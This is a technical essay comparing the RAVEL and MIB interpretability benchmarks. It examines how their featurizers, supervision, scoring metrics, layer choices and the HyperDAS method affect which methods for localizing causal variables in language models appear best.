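In RAVEL, Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the features, with an L1 penalty that pushes most of the classifier's weights to zero. They used the features whose weights exceeded a small threshold as Π. This step needs attribute labels. The RAVEL results list the supervision of both PCA and the SAE as "None", which is right for the featurizer but not for the whole procedure.

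Choosing features with a classifier has the same problem as probing, since the model may not use the features that predict the attribute. An L1 penalty also tends to discard redundant features. Suppose two SAE features are active for Asian cities and the model uses both. Either one is enough to predict the continent, so the classifier may keep only one. Swapping that feature leaves the other at its old value, and the model's answer may not change.

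For verbs, the labels don't distinguish one attribute from another. Each verb has its own definition, past tense, pronunciation and singular form, so all four attributes sort the verbs into the same classes, with one verb per class. A classifier trained on these labels can learn to recognize the verb, but nothing in the labels favors features for the past tense over features for the pronunciation. Expected outputs do distinguish the attributes, because "expanded" and "expands" are different answers.

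In MIB, Mueller and colleagues instead chose the features with a DBM mask trained on interventions. The gates use the same formula but apply to principal components or SAE features instead of the original coordinates. The mask selects features by their effect on the output and can keep both duplicates if both matter. The SAE baseline in MIB therefore gets the same expected outputs as DBM and DAS, and only its featurizer is unsupervised.

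MIB applies DBM's mask to the original coordinates, to principal components and to SAE features. These three methods differ mainly in their coordinates, so a gap between their results is evidence about the coordinates. In RAVEL, a gap between the SAE and DBM could come from the SAE's features or from the classifier that picked them.

Karvonen and colleagues also use a mask, but they train it on 7,000 examples, half of which require the targeted attribute to change and half another attribute to stay the same. Unlike RAVEL's own SAE, their SAEs therefore get help with isolating an attribute.

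Even the best selection of features from an SAE can't make up for a poor set of features. Karvonen and colleagues describe feature absorption, a failure that can arise when one concept implies another, as India implies Asia. If an SAE has a feature for each, both are active for Mumbai. It is sparser for only the India feature to be active for Indian cities and for the Asia feature to cover the rest of the continent. Swapping the Asia feature would then have no effect for Mumbai, and swapping the India feature would change country and continent together. RAVEL's city attributes contain many such implications.

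### A purpose-built SAE or a public one

The suites also used SAEs from different sources. For each entity type, Huang and colleagues collected 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that mentioned an entity from the training set, and trained an SAE on Llama2-7B's activations for those sentences at the site where they would later intervene. Each SAE had 16,384 features, four times the number of coordinates in an activation vector. Mueller and colleagues used public SAEs that other researchers had trained on general text, GemmaScope for Gemma and LlamaScope for Llama.

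RAVEL's SAE has an advantage because its training activations all come from the right place and concern the right type of entity, so it doesn't need features for computer code or French grammar. But it was trained on only 100,000 activations, about six for each of its 16,384 features. The public SAEs were trained on far more text, but they have to cover everything the model might read, and it's not obvious that they would have a feature for, say, the position of the correct option in a list of four.

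So RAVEL trains its SAE on relevant data but has a weak way to choose features, while MIB uses SAEs trained on general data and chooses features with a stronger method. If an SAE does well in one suite and badly in the other, we can't tell from that alone which difference is responsible. Using published SAEs lets MIB test the ones researchers actually use, but it limits the comparison to models that have them, which is presumably why MIB reports no SAE result for Qwen-2.5-0.5B.

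### Learning a subspace from labels or from interventions

The remaining baselines learn the coordinates and the feature together, as a k-dimensional subspace. The swap is again h_b + RᵀR(h_c − h_b), where the k orthonormal rows of R span the subspace.

RAVEL's relaxed linear adversarial probe, or RLAP, learns R from attribute labels. Its objective is

min over θ, max over R: Σ CE(θᵀ(I − RᵀR)h, attribute value of the entity)

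(I − RᵀR)h is the activation with the k directions removed, and θ is a linear classifier. Training adjusts θ to predict the attribute from what is left, and adjusts R to make that prediction as bad as possible. If the best linear classifier fails, the removed directions must have contained all the information about the attribute that a linear classifier could use. Research on erasure deletes these directions, but in RAVEL, Huang and colleagues swap them between the base and counterfactual runs.

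RLAP is trained without interventions. It finds directions from which the attribute can be read, and the test then checks whether the model itself reads the attribute from them. For attributes with a very large number of values, Huang and colleagues used only the first token of the value as the label, so two values with the same first token count as the same.

DAS learns R from expected outputs. In each training step, the language model first runs on the counterfactual input, which gives h_c. It then runs on the base input with the swapped vector at the site and produces an output. The loss is

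L_Cause = CE(output after the swap, expected output)

Training updates only R, using gradients passed back from the output through the later layers. The original DAS learned a full rotation of the space and swapped the first k rotated coordinates. For Llama2-7B, that would be a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, or almost 17 million numbers. But the swap depends only on the subspace, so Huang and colleagues learn just the k rows that span it. With k = 128, that leaves about 524,000 numbers, compared with 4,096 for DBM.

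RLAP and DAS perform the same operation at test time and differ only in the subspace they found. Comparing them at equal k therefore roughly measures how much more one learns from expected outputs than from attribute labels.

### Leaving the other attributes alone

In RAVEL, the DAS loss covers only half of what the benchmark tests. When the target is the continent, DAS trains on base prompts about the continent but not on those about the language, where the answer should stay the same. A subspace that contains both attributes would therefore satisfy the loss perfectly.

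Huang and colleagues therefore introduced multi-task versions of both methods, MDBM and MDAS. For every other attribute A*, they add a loss for prompts that ask about A*:

L_Iso(A*) = CE(output after the swap, the base entity's own value of A*)

The total loss for MDAS is L_Cause plus the average of L_Iso over the other attributes. A city has six attributes, so if the target is the continent, each of the other five gets a weight of one fifth. RAVEL's overall measure, the Disentangle score, uses the same weights. It is the average of a Cause score (how often the targeted attribute changes as it should) and an Iso score (how often the others stay the same). MDAS therefore trains on a smooth version of the score used to evaluate it.

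As expected, the added loss raised the average Iso score for new cities from 51% with DAS to 90% with MDAS, while the Cause score fell from 73% to 57%. The loss also makes DBM's penalty on m unnecessary. MDBM generally worked better without the penalty, because a mask that swaps too many coordinates disturbs the other attributes and so increases the loss anyway.

MIB has no separate multi-task versions, but it hardly needs them. Its high-level causal model gives an expected output for every pair, including pairs where nothing should change, such as the letters-only pairs for the position variable in MCQA. Ordinary DAS in MIB therefore already learns what to leave alone, and is closer to MDAS than to RAVEL's DAS. Here is what each method gets in the two suites:

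| Method | Help in RAVEL | Help in MIB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full vector | None | None |
| PCA | Activations; attribute labels to choose components | Activations; expected outputs to choose components |
| SAE | Activations; attribute labels to choose features | Public SAE; expected outputs to choose features |
| RLAP | Attribute labels | Not included |
| DBM, DAS | Expected outputs for the targeted attribute only | Expected outputs, including pairs where the output should stay the same |
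| MDBM, MDAS | Expected outputs for all attributes | No separate version |

Only the full-vector baseline receives the same supervision in both suites, so other methods that appear under the same name in both results tables can have received quite different amounts.

### What the expected outputs are worth

Expected outputs require someone to first write a causal model that computes them. Muratore and Mathis measured how much a method loses without them. Their own method learns a subspace as DAS does, but gets its targets from the language model. For MCQA, the researcher supplies only the list of option letters in each prompt and the rule that the swap should transfer the position, and does not have to say which option is right. If the model puts most of its probability on the fourth option in the counterfactual prompt, the target after the swap is the same distribution over the four options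 in the base prompt.

They separated the value of the expected outputs from the value of MIB's carefully matched pairs, using the position variable at one site in Gemma-2-2B. The subspace size, the optimizer and the number of updates stayed the same throughout. The accuracies (in percent, averaged over three runs) were:

| Pairs used for training | Target from the model's own answers | Target from the causal model |
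| --- | --- | --- |
| MIB's original pairs | 89.94 | 91.40 |
| Same prompts, shuffled into new pairs | 89.87 | 90.06 |

The range is about 1.5 points. The variety of counterfactual prompts mattered more. When the method drew them only from the 108 base prompts, instead of from MIB's separate counterfactual prompts, accuracy with the model's own answers fell to 84.24%. When it drew on all 383 usable prompts, accuracy rose to 90.84%, close to the result with full supervision.

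This result is for one variable at one site, in a task whose prompt lists the possible answers. For the carry, writing down the two possible answers requires solving the sum first. On the city attributes, where the model's probabilities are spread over many values, the method did worse than DAS. Still, the experiment suggests that some of the advantage of "supervised" methods comes from seeing many different swaps, and less from knowing the right answer to each.

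The expected answer used in training can be either the official answer or the model's own. On ARC, Gemma answers about a fifth of the training questions wrongly. Muratore and Mathis kept these questions and trained one subspace on the official answers and another on the model's own probabilities. The subspace trained on official answers did slightly better on MIB's score, at 71.5% against 70.0%. That score compares the output with the official answer on questions the model gets right. They then tested whether the swap carried over the model's wrong choice, using 111 pairs where the model was wrong about the counterfactual question. The subspace trained on official answers did worse on this test, carrying over the wrong choice in 72% of cases, against 86% for the one trained on the model's own probabilities.

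### How large the subspace should be

For DAS and RLAP, the researcher must choose k, the dimension of the subspace. A larger subspace is more likely to contain the whole variable, but it also contains more unrelated information. Huang and colleagues found this tradeoff across methods, with larger features generally raising the Cause score and lowering the Iso score.

They tried subspaces with k = 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions, from under 1% to half of the space, and kept whichever did best on separate development data. RLAP usually did best with 32 or 128 dimensions on attributes that a linear classifier could predict well. DAS and MDAS did better with more. According to the main text, MDAS can score highly with only about 4% of the dimensions, but the appendix shows that 512 or 2,048 dimensions gave a higher score for most attributes. A subspace that takes up half of the residual stream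 localizes a variable rather weakly, even if it passes the test.

PCA came closest to swapping the full vector. The classifier mostly selected the first principal components at every penalty Huang and colleagues used, and the largest selection did best for most attributes. With that selection, PCA swapped most of what varies between prompts, and its overall score was within about a point of the full vector's.

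Other work uses far smaller subspaces. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) follows CausalGym in learning a single direction. This makes sense for minimal pairs such as "author" and "authors", whose difference can be one number, low for singular and high for plural. Fitting RAVEL's 158 countries on one line would be much harder, because the model would have to distinguish each country by its position alone. The right k therefore depends on the variable, and using one value for a whole suite would favor some tasks over others.

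Standard DAS requires a manual search over k, while a variant called Boundless DAS learns k through soft boundaries that gradient descent can move (*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, 2026). Karvonen and colleagues use a similar method to estimate the best performance an SAE could achieve. They jointly train a rotation and a mask over the rotated coordinates. This method reached a Disentangle score of 0.87 on their version of RAVEL.

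### Training budgets and tuning

That 0.87 came from ten passes through the training data, while the SAE masks were trained for two. Karvonen and colleagues justify the extra passes by the larger number of values to learn, and they judged convergence by eye. This is reasonable for an upper reference point, but the longer training may explain part of the gap between it and the SAEs.

Equal budgets are hard to define because the methods need very different amounts of computation. In RAVEL, one pass over 100,000 stored activations took about 100 seconds for the SAE, which does not run the language model during training. For only 1,000 examples, DAS with 128 dimensions took about 50 seconds and DBM about 35. RLAP took an hour for its 100 iterations. With the same number of examples, DAS would use far more computing time than the SAE, while with equal time the SAE would train on far more data.

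Each method also gets help from tuning. Huang and colleagues searched its settings on development data and picked those with the best score. Intervention results influence RLAP only through the choice of k by Disentangle score. The search tried only four subspace sizes for RLAP and DAS and four penalty strengths for PCA, so a method whose best setting fell between two of these values would look somewhat worse than it is.

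Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that their hyperparameter search for MIB was not exhaustive. A baseline may therefore score low only because nobody found good settings for it, and a new method can come out ahead simply because its inventors tuned it more. Muratore and Mathis provide some evidence of this. They report that MIB's published baselines had fewer training updates than their method and trained only on the benchmark's own pairs. When they gave DAS the same data and number of updates, it performed about as well as their method.

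MIB's published scores also come from single training runs. At the one site where Muratore and Mathis trained their method three times, accuracy varied by about 0.9 points either way, which is roughly how much one test pair changes the score. A one-point lead in an MCQA column is therefore too small to rank two methods.

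## How an intervention is scored

A benchmark combines the language model's answers after thousands of interventions into a score. RAVEL measures how often the targeted attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. MIB measures how often the model's answer matches the causal model's prediction, except in the indirect-object task, where it measures an error. Baselines differ between variables, so a score of 50% in MIB is a good result for one variable but no better than not intervening for another.

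### Cause, Iso and Disentangle

Let N_Π(b, c) be the language model's output on the base input b when the feature Π takes its value from the counterfactual input c. Let A(b) and A(c) be the values of attribute A for the entities in the two prompts. To compute the Cause score of a feature for A, Huang and colleagues use base prompts that ask about A:

Cause(A) = share of pairs with N_Π(b, c) = A(c)

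For the Iso score, the base prompts ask about some other attribute B, which should keep its value:

Iso(A) = average, over all attributes B other than A, of the share of pairs with N_Π(b, c) = B(b)

The overall measure gives the two equal weight:

Disentangle(A) = ½ (Cause(A) + Iso(A))

When the continent feature from Tokyo is swapped into prompts about Paris, the Cause score rises if the model answers "Asia" when asked for the continent, and the Iso score rises if it still answers "French" when asked for the language. Any other answer counts as a failure, so Iso drops by the same amount whether the model answers "Japanese" or produces nonsense.

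RAVEL then averages the scores over the attributes of each entity type, and averages those results over the five types. Because cities have six attributes and verbs have four, each city attribute makes up 1/30 of the final score and each verb attribute 1/20. *HyperDAS* (2025), which trains a second network to choose where to intervene, uses the same measures.

### What the average hides

Two methods for finding the continent can have the same Disentangle score even though their features behave very differently. For example, a method with a Cause score of 0.9 and an Iso score of 0.3 has a Disentangle score of 0.6. Intervening on its feature nearly always changes the continent but usually disturbs the other attributes too. A method that scores 0.6 on both Cause and Iso also has a Disentangle score of 0.6.

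This happens in RAVEL's real results. Here are the scores for verbs that the methods had not seen in training (in percent):

| Attribute | DAS: Cause | DAS: Iso | MDAS: Cause | MDAS: Iso |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definition | 12.0 | 90.3 | 6.5 | 97.6 |
| Past tense | 92.0 | 11.9 | 1.2 | 88.4 |
| Pronunciation | 19.5 | 89.4 | 25.0 | 89.5 |
| Singular form | 85.8 | 13.6 | 2.5 | 85.4 |
| Average | 52.3 | 51.3 | 8.8 | 90.2 |

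The Disentangle scores are close, at 51.8% for DAS and 49.5% for MDAS, but MDAS preserves the other attributes mainly because its features hardly change anything. None of the four DAS features is balanced, although their average looks balanced. The features for the past tense and the singular form change nearly everything, while those for the definition and the pronunciation change very little.

Averaging the Iso and Cause scores can give very different features about the same score. A feature that does nothing has an Iso score near 100% and a Cause score near 0%, while one that perfectly copies everything about the new verb has an Iso score near 0% and a Cause score near 100%. Both average about 50%. When neither kind of feature scores clearly higher, a small difference on the development data can decide which kind the researcher keeps.

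Huang and colleagues don't report a score for making no intervention, but we can estimate it. In that case, the Iso score is the model's ordinary accuracy, which is between 94% and 97% for every entity type. The Cause score can't be negative, so the Disentangle score must be at least 47% or 48%. On new entities, the full-vector baseline scored 40.5%, PCA 39.5% and the SAE 48.6%. By this measure, swapping the whole vector is worse than not intervening, because it disturbs the other attributes without reliably transferring the targeted one.

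A harmonic mean, which is low whenever either part is low, would separate these cases better. The two imaginary methods would score 0.45 and 0.60, and doing nothing would score close to 0.

### Larger features change more of everything

Larger features tend to raise the Cause score and lower the Iso score. Huang and colleagues found this pattern with features that took up from about 1% to about half of the available dimensions.

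This makes it hard to compare methods that use features of different sizes. A method with a higher Cause score and a lower Iso score than another may simply be swapping a larger feature. One method is clearly better than another when it does better on one score without doing worse on the other.

In MIB, Mueller and colleagues fixed the size of the DAS subspace for each variable. They used 16 dimensions for the position of the correct option and for the carry, an eighth of the residual stream for city attributes (288 dimensions in Gemma-2-2B), and half of it for the answer token (1,152 dimensions). The size of each mask is learned in training, which included no penalty for large features, so a mask can swap any number of coordinates as long as the model gives the right answers.

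The score in MIB's causal-variable track doesn't penalize large features. The circuit track accounts for size by measuring each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and using the area under the resulting curve. The causal-variable track could do something similar with the number of dimensions.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

For most tasks, MIB uses a single measure, interchange intervention accuracy. If H_X(b, c) is again the output of the causal model on b with the variable X set to its value from c, then over n test pairs

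IIA = (1/n) Σ 1{N_Π(b, c) = H_X(b, c)}

where 1{…} is 1 if the two outputs are the same and 0 otherwise. Arad and colleagues kept this measure for the BlackboxNLP competition, under the name "faithfulness".

IIA does not score what should change and what should stay the same separately, so the mix of test pairs determines how much each counts. For city attributes, half of the base prompts ask about the targeted attribute, so the weights are nearly those of the Disentangle score. For the position of the correct option, two thirds of the pairs require a different answer.

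MIB also scores each variable separately. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) is stricter and counts a pair only if the outputs match for every variable in the causal model. If two variables each match on 80% of pairs, both might match on as few as 60%. The paper also objects that a single overall score doesn't show for which inputs the causal model is right. A score of 70% could mean that the causal model fits most questions perfectly and the rest not at all, or that it fits every question fairly well. The paper proposes looking for subsets of inputs that are consistent with one another under these swaps.

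### The score for doing nothing

In some test pairs, the expected output is the same as the base answer. An intervention that has no effect passes all of them. MIB discards pairs that the model answers wrongly to begin with, so the no-intervention score is

S₀ = share of pairs with H_X(b, c) = H(b)

Mueller and colleagues don't list this score in their results, but we can calculate it from the way they built the pairs.

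For the position of the correct option, the expected answer stays the same only in the MIB counterfactuals that change just the letters. MIB gives its three kinds of counterfactual equal weight, so the no-intervention score is (0 + 1 + 0)/3, or 33%. After discarding wrong answers, Muratore and Mathis had 50, 35 and 37 usable pairs of the three kinds for Gemma. Pooling these pairs would lower the score to 35/122, or 29%.

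For the answer token, the expected letter nearly always differs from the base answer, so the no-intervention score is close to 0.

For the carry, the answer always changes in the special half of the pairs. In the random half, the two sums have the same carry with probability 1 − 0.495 = 0.505. Doing nothing therefore scores ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.505, or about 25%.

An intervention that does nothing scores at least 50% on MIB's city attributes, because half of the base prompts ask about an attribute that should not change. The other half ask about the targeted attribute, where doing nothing is right only when the two cities share its value. If a fraction p of the pairs do, the score is ½ + ½p. With six equally common continents, p would be 1/6 and the score about 58%. For countries, p should be small, so the score should be close to 50%.

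We can check these figures against Muratore and Mathis's control, the random subspace of the same size as the one in DAS. This is how its scores, averaged over layers, compare (in percent):

| Variable | Calculated score for doing nothing | Random subspace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position of the correct option | 33 | 33 |
| Answer token | close to 0 | 7 to 19 |
| Carry | 25 | 26 |
| Country | slightly over 50 | 50 to 51 |
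| Language | over 50 | 55 to 56 |
| Continent | 58 or more | 61 to 62 |

The match is close everywhere except for the answer token, probably because of feature size. A random subspace with k of d dimensions contains, on average, a fraction k/d of the squared length of any given difference between two activation vectors. With 16 of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, that fraction is 0.7%, which barely affects the model. With half of the dimensions, it is 50%, which is sometimes enough to transfer the new letter. A random subspace is therefore the more demanding control for large features, because it shows how much size alone can achieve.

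### MIB's scores next to these baselines

MIB reports each method's average score across layers, followed by the score at its best layer. For the carry in Gemma, the averages range from 29% to 33%, and MIB describes the results as "at chance". That is fair for the averages, which are only a few points above 25%, but the best layers reach 44%, which looks more promising.

However, a feature can score about 50% without holding the carry. One that copies the whole answer does so by passing all of the special pairs and failing nearly all of the random ones. Swapping the whole vector in Llama, which cannot isolate anything, reaches 45% at the best layer. Only a score well above 50% would be hard to explain this way. DAS gets 65% at its best layer in Llama, but as we have seen, it seems to have found the tens digit of the answer there.

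Averaged over layers, the SAE features score 49% for a city's country in Gemma, no measurable improvement over a random subspace, which scores 50%. At the best layer, the SAE does slightly better, with 56% against 51%. Both score higher on continents, where the SAE gets 64% and the random subspace gets 61%. MIB adds the SAE's reconstruction error back after each swap, so a mask that selects no features leaves the model unchanged.

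DAS averages 75% for continent and 57% for country in the same model. The random subspace accounts for 11 points of this 18-point gap, because two random cities are much more likely to share a continent than a country. Continent is still easier to isolate, but the difference is smaller than in the raw scores.

To compare variables, we can rescale a score s to (s − S₀)/(1 − S₀), where S₀ is the score for doing nothing. Doing nothing then gets 0 and a perfect intervention gets 1. For Gemma on multiple-choice questions, the PCA baseline averages 57% for the answer token and 52% for the position, which rescale to roughly 0.57 and 0.28.

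Rescaling doesn't change the order of the methods within one column of MIB's results, since they all have the same no-intervention score. It can change the order in an average over several variables, but only if the variables have different no-intervention scores, because a one-point gain then counts for more on variables with less room to improve.

### Squared error for the indirect object

For the indirect-object task, where IIA would give doing nothing 100% for the subject's name, MIB uses the squared error between the predicted and observed logit differences:

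error = average of (D_N − D_H)²

Here D_N is the indirect object's logit minus the subject's in GPT-2 Small after the intervention, and D_H is the difference the causal model predicts. Lower scores are better.

Muratore and Mathis calculated the errors for some simple interventions and set them beside the published ones:

| Intervention | Error for the subject's position | Error for the subject's name |
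| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.19 | 5.39 |
| Random subspace | 5.87 | 3.69 |
| Full vector | 2.45 | 2.82 |
| DAS, as published | 2.20 | 2.08 |

An intervention can improve the error while making the accuracy worse. Swapping the whole vector for the name lowers the accuracy from 100% to 95.7%, but it also lowers the error from 5.39 to 2.82. The error is the better guide here, because the swap moves the preference toward its expected value.

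An error of 0 is not a realistic target, though. The causal model predicts the same number for every sentence with a given kind of swap, whereas the real logit difference varies from one sentence to the next. We can estimate this variation from the two errors for doing nothing. Let m be the mean of the unmodified logit difference and v its variance. Since the three kinds of counterfactual are equally common,

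v + ⅔(m + 1.19)² + ⅓(m − 2.82)² = 16.19

v + ⅔(m − 1.29)² + ⅓(m − 2.82)² = 5.39

The solution is m ≈ 3.3 and v ≈ 2.5. If an intervention moved every sentence by the right amount on average but left this variation unchanged, its error would still be about 2.5. The published DAS errors are slightly lower. Much of the remaining error may therefore come from the simplicity of the causal model, and small differences between the trained methods are weak evidence of which one has found the variable.

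The choice of heads matters much more. Mueller and colleagues swapped the full output of various combinations of the four heads. For the name, swapping one combination of three heads gave an error of 10.20, almost twice the error with no swap, presumably because those heads also carry the position.

### What an exact match leaves out

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, point out that IIA applies a threshold to a continuous quantity. In tasks with two competing answers, this quantity is the log odds, the logit of the counterfactual answer minus that of the base answer. Suppose the log odds are −4 before an intervention. Raising them to −0.1 counts as a failure and raising them to 0.1 as a success, although the effects are almost the same. Raising them to 8 scores no higher than raising them to 0.1.

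In one example, Qwen-2.5-0.5B completes a movie review with "great" or "terrible". Swapping the whole vector at the last state before the output moves the log odds exactly as far as replacing the entire input would. Swapping only a single direction learned by DAS moves them three times as far on average. CausalGym's score is based on log odds, so it shows this difference even when IIA cannot because the whole-vector swap already produces the expected word.

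Muratore and Mathis found a similar loss of information in their experiment on science questions. Over all test pairs, the subspace trained on the model's full probabilities transferred the model's choice in 94.8% of cases, and one trained only on its top answer did so in 92.9%. However, the second subspace was much worse at transferring how confident the model was. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, was 0.117, compared with 0.020 for the first.

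Exact-match scoring can also miss a partial success. At one layer in Gemma, their method produced the expected sum in 46.3% of the carry tests, but the model ranked the expected sum above the one with the opposite carry in 71.3%. In about a quarter of the tests, then, the model ranked the two sums correctly but wrote some other number. The more lenient rule needs its own baseline, because an intervention that scrambled the answer completely would still produce the correct ranking about half the time.

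The choice between these rules can reverse a ranking. In a related experiment, Muratore and Mathis trained edits to set the carry directly, without a counterfactual prompt. They trained one version only to make the requested sum more probable than the other sum, and trained a second version to also keep the model's probability on those two sums. The first version scored higher when they compared the probabilities of the two sums (93.2% against 77.3%), but the second scored higher when the model wrote out its answer freely (75.0% against 63.7%). The first version had moved most of the probability to numbers that were neither of the two sums, leaving only 0.29 on them, compared with 0.66 for the second.

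A benchmark scores an intervention only on the questions in its test. If intervening on a country feature also changes the model's answers about a city's latitude or time zone, the feature loses no points in MIB, which leaves those attributes out. In RAVEL, the same side effect would lower the feature's Iso score.

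## Choice of layers and token positions

Before a method can learn a feature, researchers have to choose which layer and token position to search. Llama2-7B has 32 layers, so a 20-token prompt has 640 sites in the residual stream alone. None of the suites tests every site, and their shortcuts for choosing sites affect which method appears best.

### How each suite picks its sites

RAVEL searches every layer of Llama2-7B but only one token, the last token of the entity's name. The model processes text from left to right, so this is the first token at which the whole name is available. At "Vie", for example, the name could still be Vienna or Vientiane. Huang and colleagues describe the restriction as a simplification to get baseline results, and they expect the best methods to use other tokens too.

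For MIB, Mueller and colleagues hand-pick a few token positions for each task, such as the last token of the prompt. They keep the best-scoring position at each layer and use these positions to compute MIB's mean and best-layer scores.

The indirect-object task uses the outputs of four attention heads in GPT-2 Small that Wang and colleagues had already identified, so methods do not search over layers. A good score on this task is evidence that a method can separate two signals within known heads, but not that it could have found those heads.

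Under the rules of BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task*, teams submitting new entries to MIB can choose their own token positions, so an entry could beat the baselines just by using a better position.

### Choosing the site on test data

Huang and colleagues ran each method at all 32 layers and reported the highest score on the test data. This makes scores look somewhat better than they are. Even if a method is equally good at every layer, its measured scores will vary by chance, and the highest of 32 independent scores is on average about two standard errors above the true value.

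How much picking the best layer raises the score depends on the number of test pairs. RAVEL has about 15,000 test pairs for new cities. At a score of 60%, the standard error is about 0.4 points, so picking the best layer adds at most about 0.8 points. For physical objects, with about 4,000 pairs, it adds at most about 1.6 points. These figures are rough because neighboring layers tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect, while many pairs share the same entities, which makes the scores noisier than the number of pairs suggests.

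The multiple-choice task is much smaller. Muratore and Mathis had 122 usable public test pairs for Gemma, which gives a standard error of 3.6 points at a score of 80%. If the errors were independent, the best of 26 equally good layers would look about seven points better than it is.

Averaging over layers doesn't fully solve the problem if the token positions are also picked on the test pairs. The highest score among three equally good positions is on average 0.85 standard errors too high, or about three points in this example. This inflates the score at every layer, so averaging doesn't remove it.

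All methods in a suite get the same number of tries, so their ranking is distorted less than their scores. Still, picking the best layer helps a method more if its results vary a lot from layer to layer. Choosing the site on development data and using the test data only once fixes this problem. Huang and colleagues had development data and used it to choose the feature size.

### Mean over layers or best layer

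MIB's two summaries can rank the methods in opposite orders. Here are the results for the answer token on ARC (Easy) with Gemma-2-2B (in percent):

| Method | Mean over layers | Best layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DAS | 88 | 94 |
| DBM | 82 | 99 |
| Full vector | 63 | 100 |

DAS leads on the mean but comes last at the best layer, where simply copying the whole vector gives the right answer every time.

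This is because some layers carry only one of the two variables at a given position. In the question about the tiger's stripes, swapping the answer token should give "H" and swapping the position should give "B". If a site holds the letter but not the position, copying the whole vector gives "H", and a learned feature has nothing to separate. DAS can only do worse here, because MIB lets it swap half of the dimensions, and any part of the letter outside that half keeps its old value.

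At a site that holds the position but not yet the letter, copying the full vector makes the model answer "B", which counts as an error. At a site that holds both, copying the full vector moves both, whereas DAS can learn to move only the letter. Layers like this lower the full vector's mean.

*PLOT* (2026), whose search method is described below, suggests which layers these are. It swapped whole vectors at the last token in the same model, on MIB's other multiple-choice task. About 77% of the answers matched the prediction for the position at layer 17, and between 96.5% and 98.5% matched the prediction for the answer token at layer 24. The model apparently computes the position first and retrieves the answer token later, which is consistent with the causal model. DAS again did worse than the whole vector on the answer token, at 87%, although the two figures come from different sets of pairs.

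On ARC, DAS scored no higher than 94% at any layer and averaged 88% across Gemma's 26 layers, so it can't have scored below 50% at more than three or four of them. Such consistent scores would hardly be possible using the last token alone, because in the earliest layers that token has received almost no information from the rest of the prompt. DAS presumably does well in those layers because MIB can use a different token at each layer, such as one within the answer options.

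The best layer's score is the right summary if the aim is to find one place where the answer token can be swapped cleanly, and on ARC that doesn't require DAS. The mean across layers is a better test of whether a method can separate variables that share a site. But the mean also includes layers where no candidate token holds the variable, so it partly measures how many layers hold the variable. That makes means hard to compare between variables or models.

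### How attributes separate with depth

RAVEL reports scores at the best layer, but scores vary greatly between layers. Huang and colleagues followed the "country" feature found by MDAS, the version of DAS that is also trained to leave other attributes unchanged, through the layers of Llama2-7B. In the early layers, the feature did not work for new cities, so its Cause score was low. Cause was fairly high from layer 8 on, but at layer 8 swapping the country still changed the other attributes about half the time, giving an Iso score of 0.5. Iso rose to 0.8 at layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaked.

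If Cause had stayed the same between those layers, the rise in Iso alone would have added 15 points to the Disentangle score for country. By comparison, going from DAS to MDAS raised the overall RAVEL score by 3.6 points on new entities. Someone who tested only layer 8 might conclude that the model can't separate a city's country from its other attributes, when the problem was that layer 8 is too early.

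At layer 7, linear probes correctly predicted the continent for 96% of cities held out of training and the country for 78%. But changing one attribute without disturbing the rest worked best about nine layers later, so probe accuracy alone would not have identified the best layer for making such changes.

The pattern may be similar in related models. *HyperDAS* (2025) found that MDAS also did best on cities around layer 15 in Llama3-8B, a newer model with 32 layers.

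### Where a carry can be

For addition, the way a model splits numbers into tokens limits which positions can hold the carry. Llama-3.1-8B treats the 25 in 17 + 25 as one token. The vector at that token can depend on both units digits, so it could hold the carry. Gemma splits 25 into a 2 and a 5. The vector at the 2 can't depend on the 5, which comes later, so it is the same for 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and 17 + 21, which doesn't. No featurizer can therefore find the carry at that token in any layer.

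Gemma also writes its answer digit by digit, so an intervention on the carry has to take effect before it writes the first digit.

Because of these differences, "the second number" describes a different kind of site in each model. A low score for the carry is evidence that the model doesn't compute it at the tokens the researchers tried, but the model might still compute it elsewhere.

### Learning token positions with HyperDAS

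*HyperDAS* learns which tokens to intervene on together with the subspace, instead of requiring researchers to pick the tokens by hand. It uses a hypernetwork, a second neural network whose output determines how to intervene on the language model. The hypernetwork takes a description of the variable, such as "the country of a city", and the language model's activations for the base and counterfactual prompts. The language model's weights don't change.

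Suppose the base prompt is "Vienna is in" and the counterfactual prompt is "I love Paris". The hypernetwork gives every pair of a base token and a counterfactual token a weight between 0 and 1, and it also gives each base token a weight for being left unchanged. The ideal result is a weight of 1 for the pair "nna" (the last token of Vienna) and "Paris", with all other base tokens left unchanged.

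During training, these choices are gradual, so that gradient descent can improve them. The replacement for base token b is a mixture

h̃_b = g_b,self h_b + Σ_c g_b,c h_c

where h_b is the token's own activation, the sum runs over the tokens of the counterfactual prompt, and the g's are the weights. The intervention is then the usual subspace swap, with h̃_b in place of a single counterfactual vector.

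The hypernetwork also adjusts the subspace. It computes a vector v from the description and the two prompts, and applies the reflection I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv) to a learned set of directions. The reflection keeps these directions at right angles to each other, so the result is always a proper subspace, which here has 128 of the 4,096 dimensions.

At test time, the method replaces the mixture with discrete pairs of tokens. It keeps a pair only if its weight is the highest for both tokens, so each token has at most one partner. To prepare for this, the second half of training adds a loss that penalizes spreading a counterfactual token's weights over several base tokens.

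That loss matters a great deal. In one comparison on occupations, three versions with different amounts of it all scored about 94% when they could use mixtures. When they had to choose single pairs, the version without the loss, which had mostly copied the last token of the occupation into many base tokens, did badly. The version with too much of the loss, which had blended many activations together, failed completely. So a version could score 94% without finding any particular token that held the attribute.

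### Hiding the question

A hypernetwork with access to the base prompt can also exploit it. Suppose the target is latitude and the base prompt is "Vienna, known for its Imperial palaces, is a city in the country of". The right answer after the swap is still "Austria", so the hypernetwork can leave the model alone whenever the prompt is about the country. When the prompt is about latitude, it can copy everything. This strategy would get excellent Cause and Iso scores without separating latitude from country.

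The hypernetwork learned this shortcut in training. To prevent this, its designers hid the part of the base prompt that starts at the first mention of the attribute. In the example, the hypernetwork could no longer read "country of" or intervene there, so it had to find a subspace for latitude that leaves the country unchanged.

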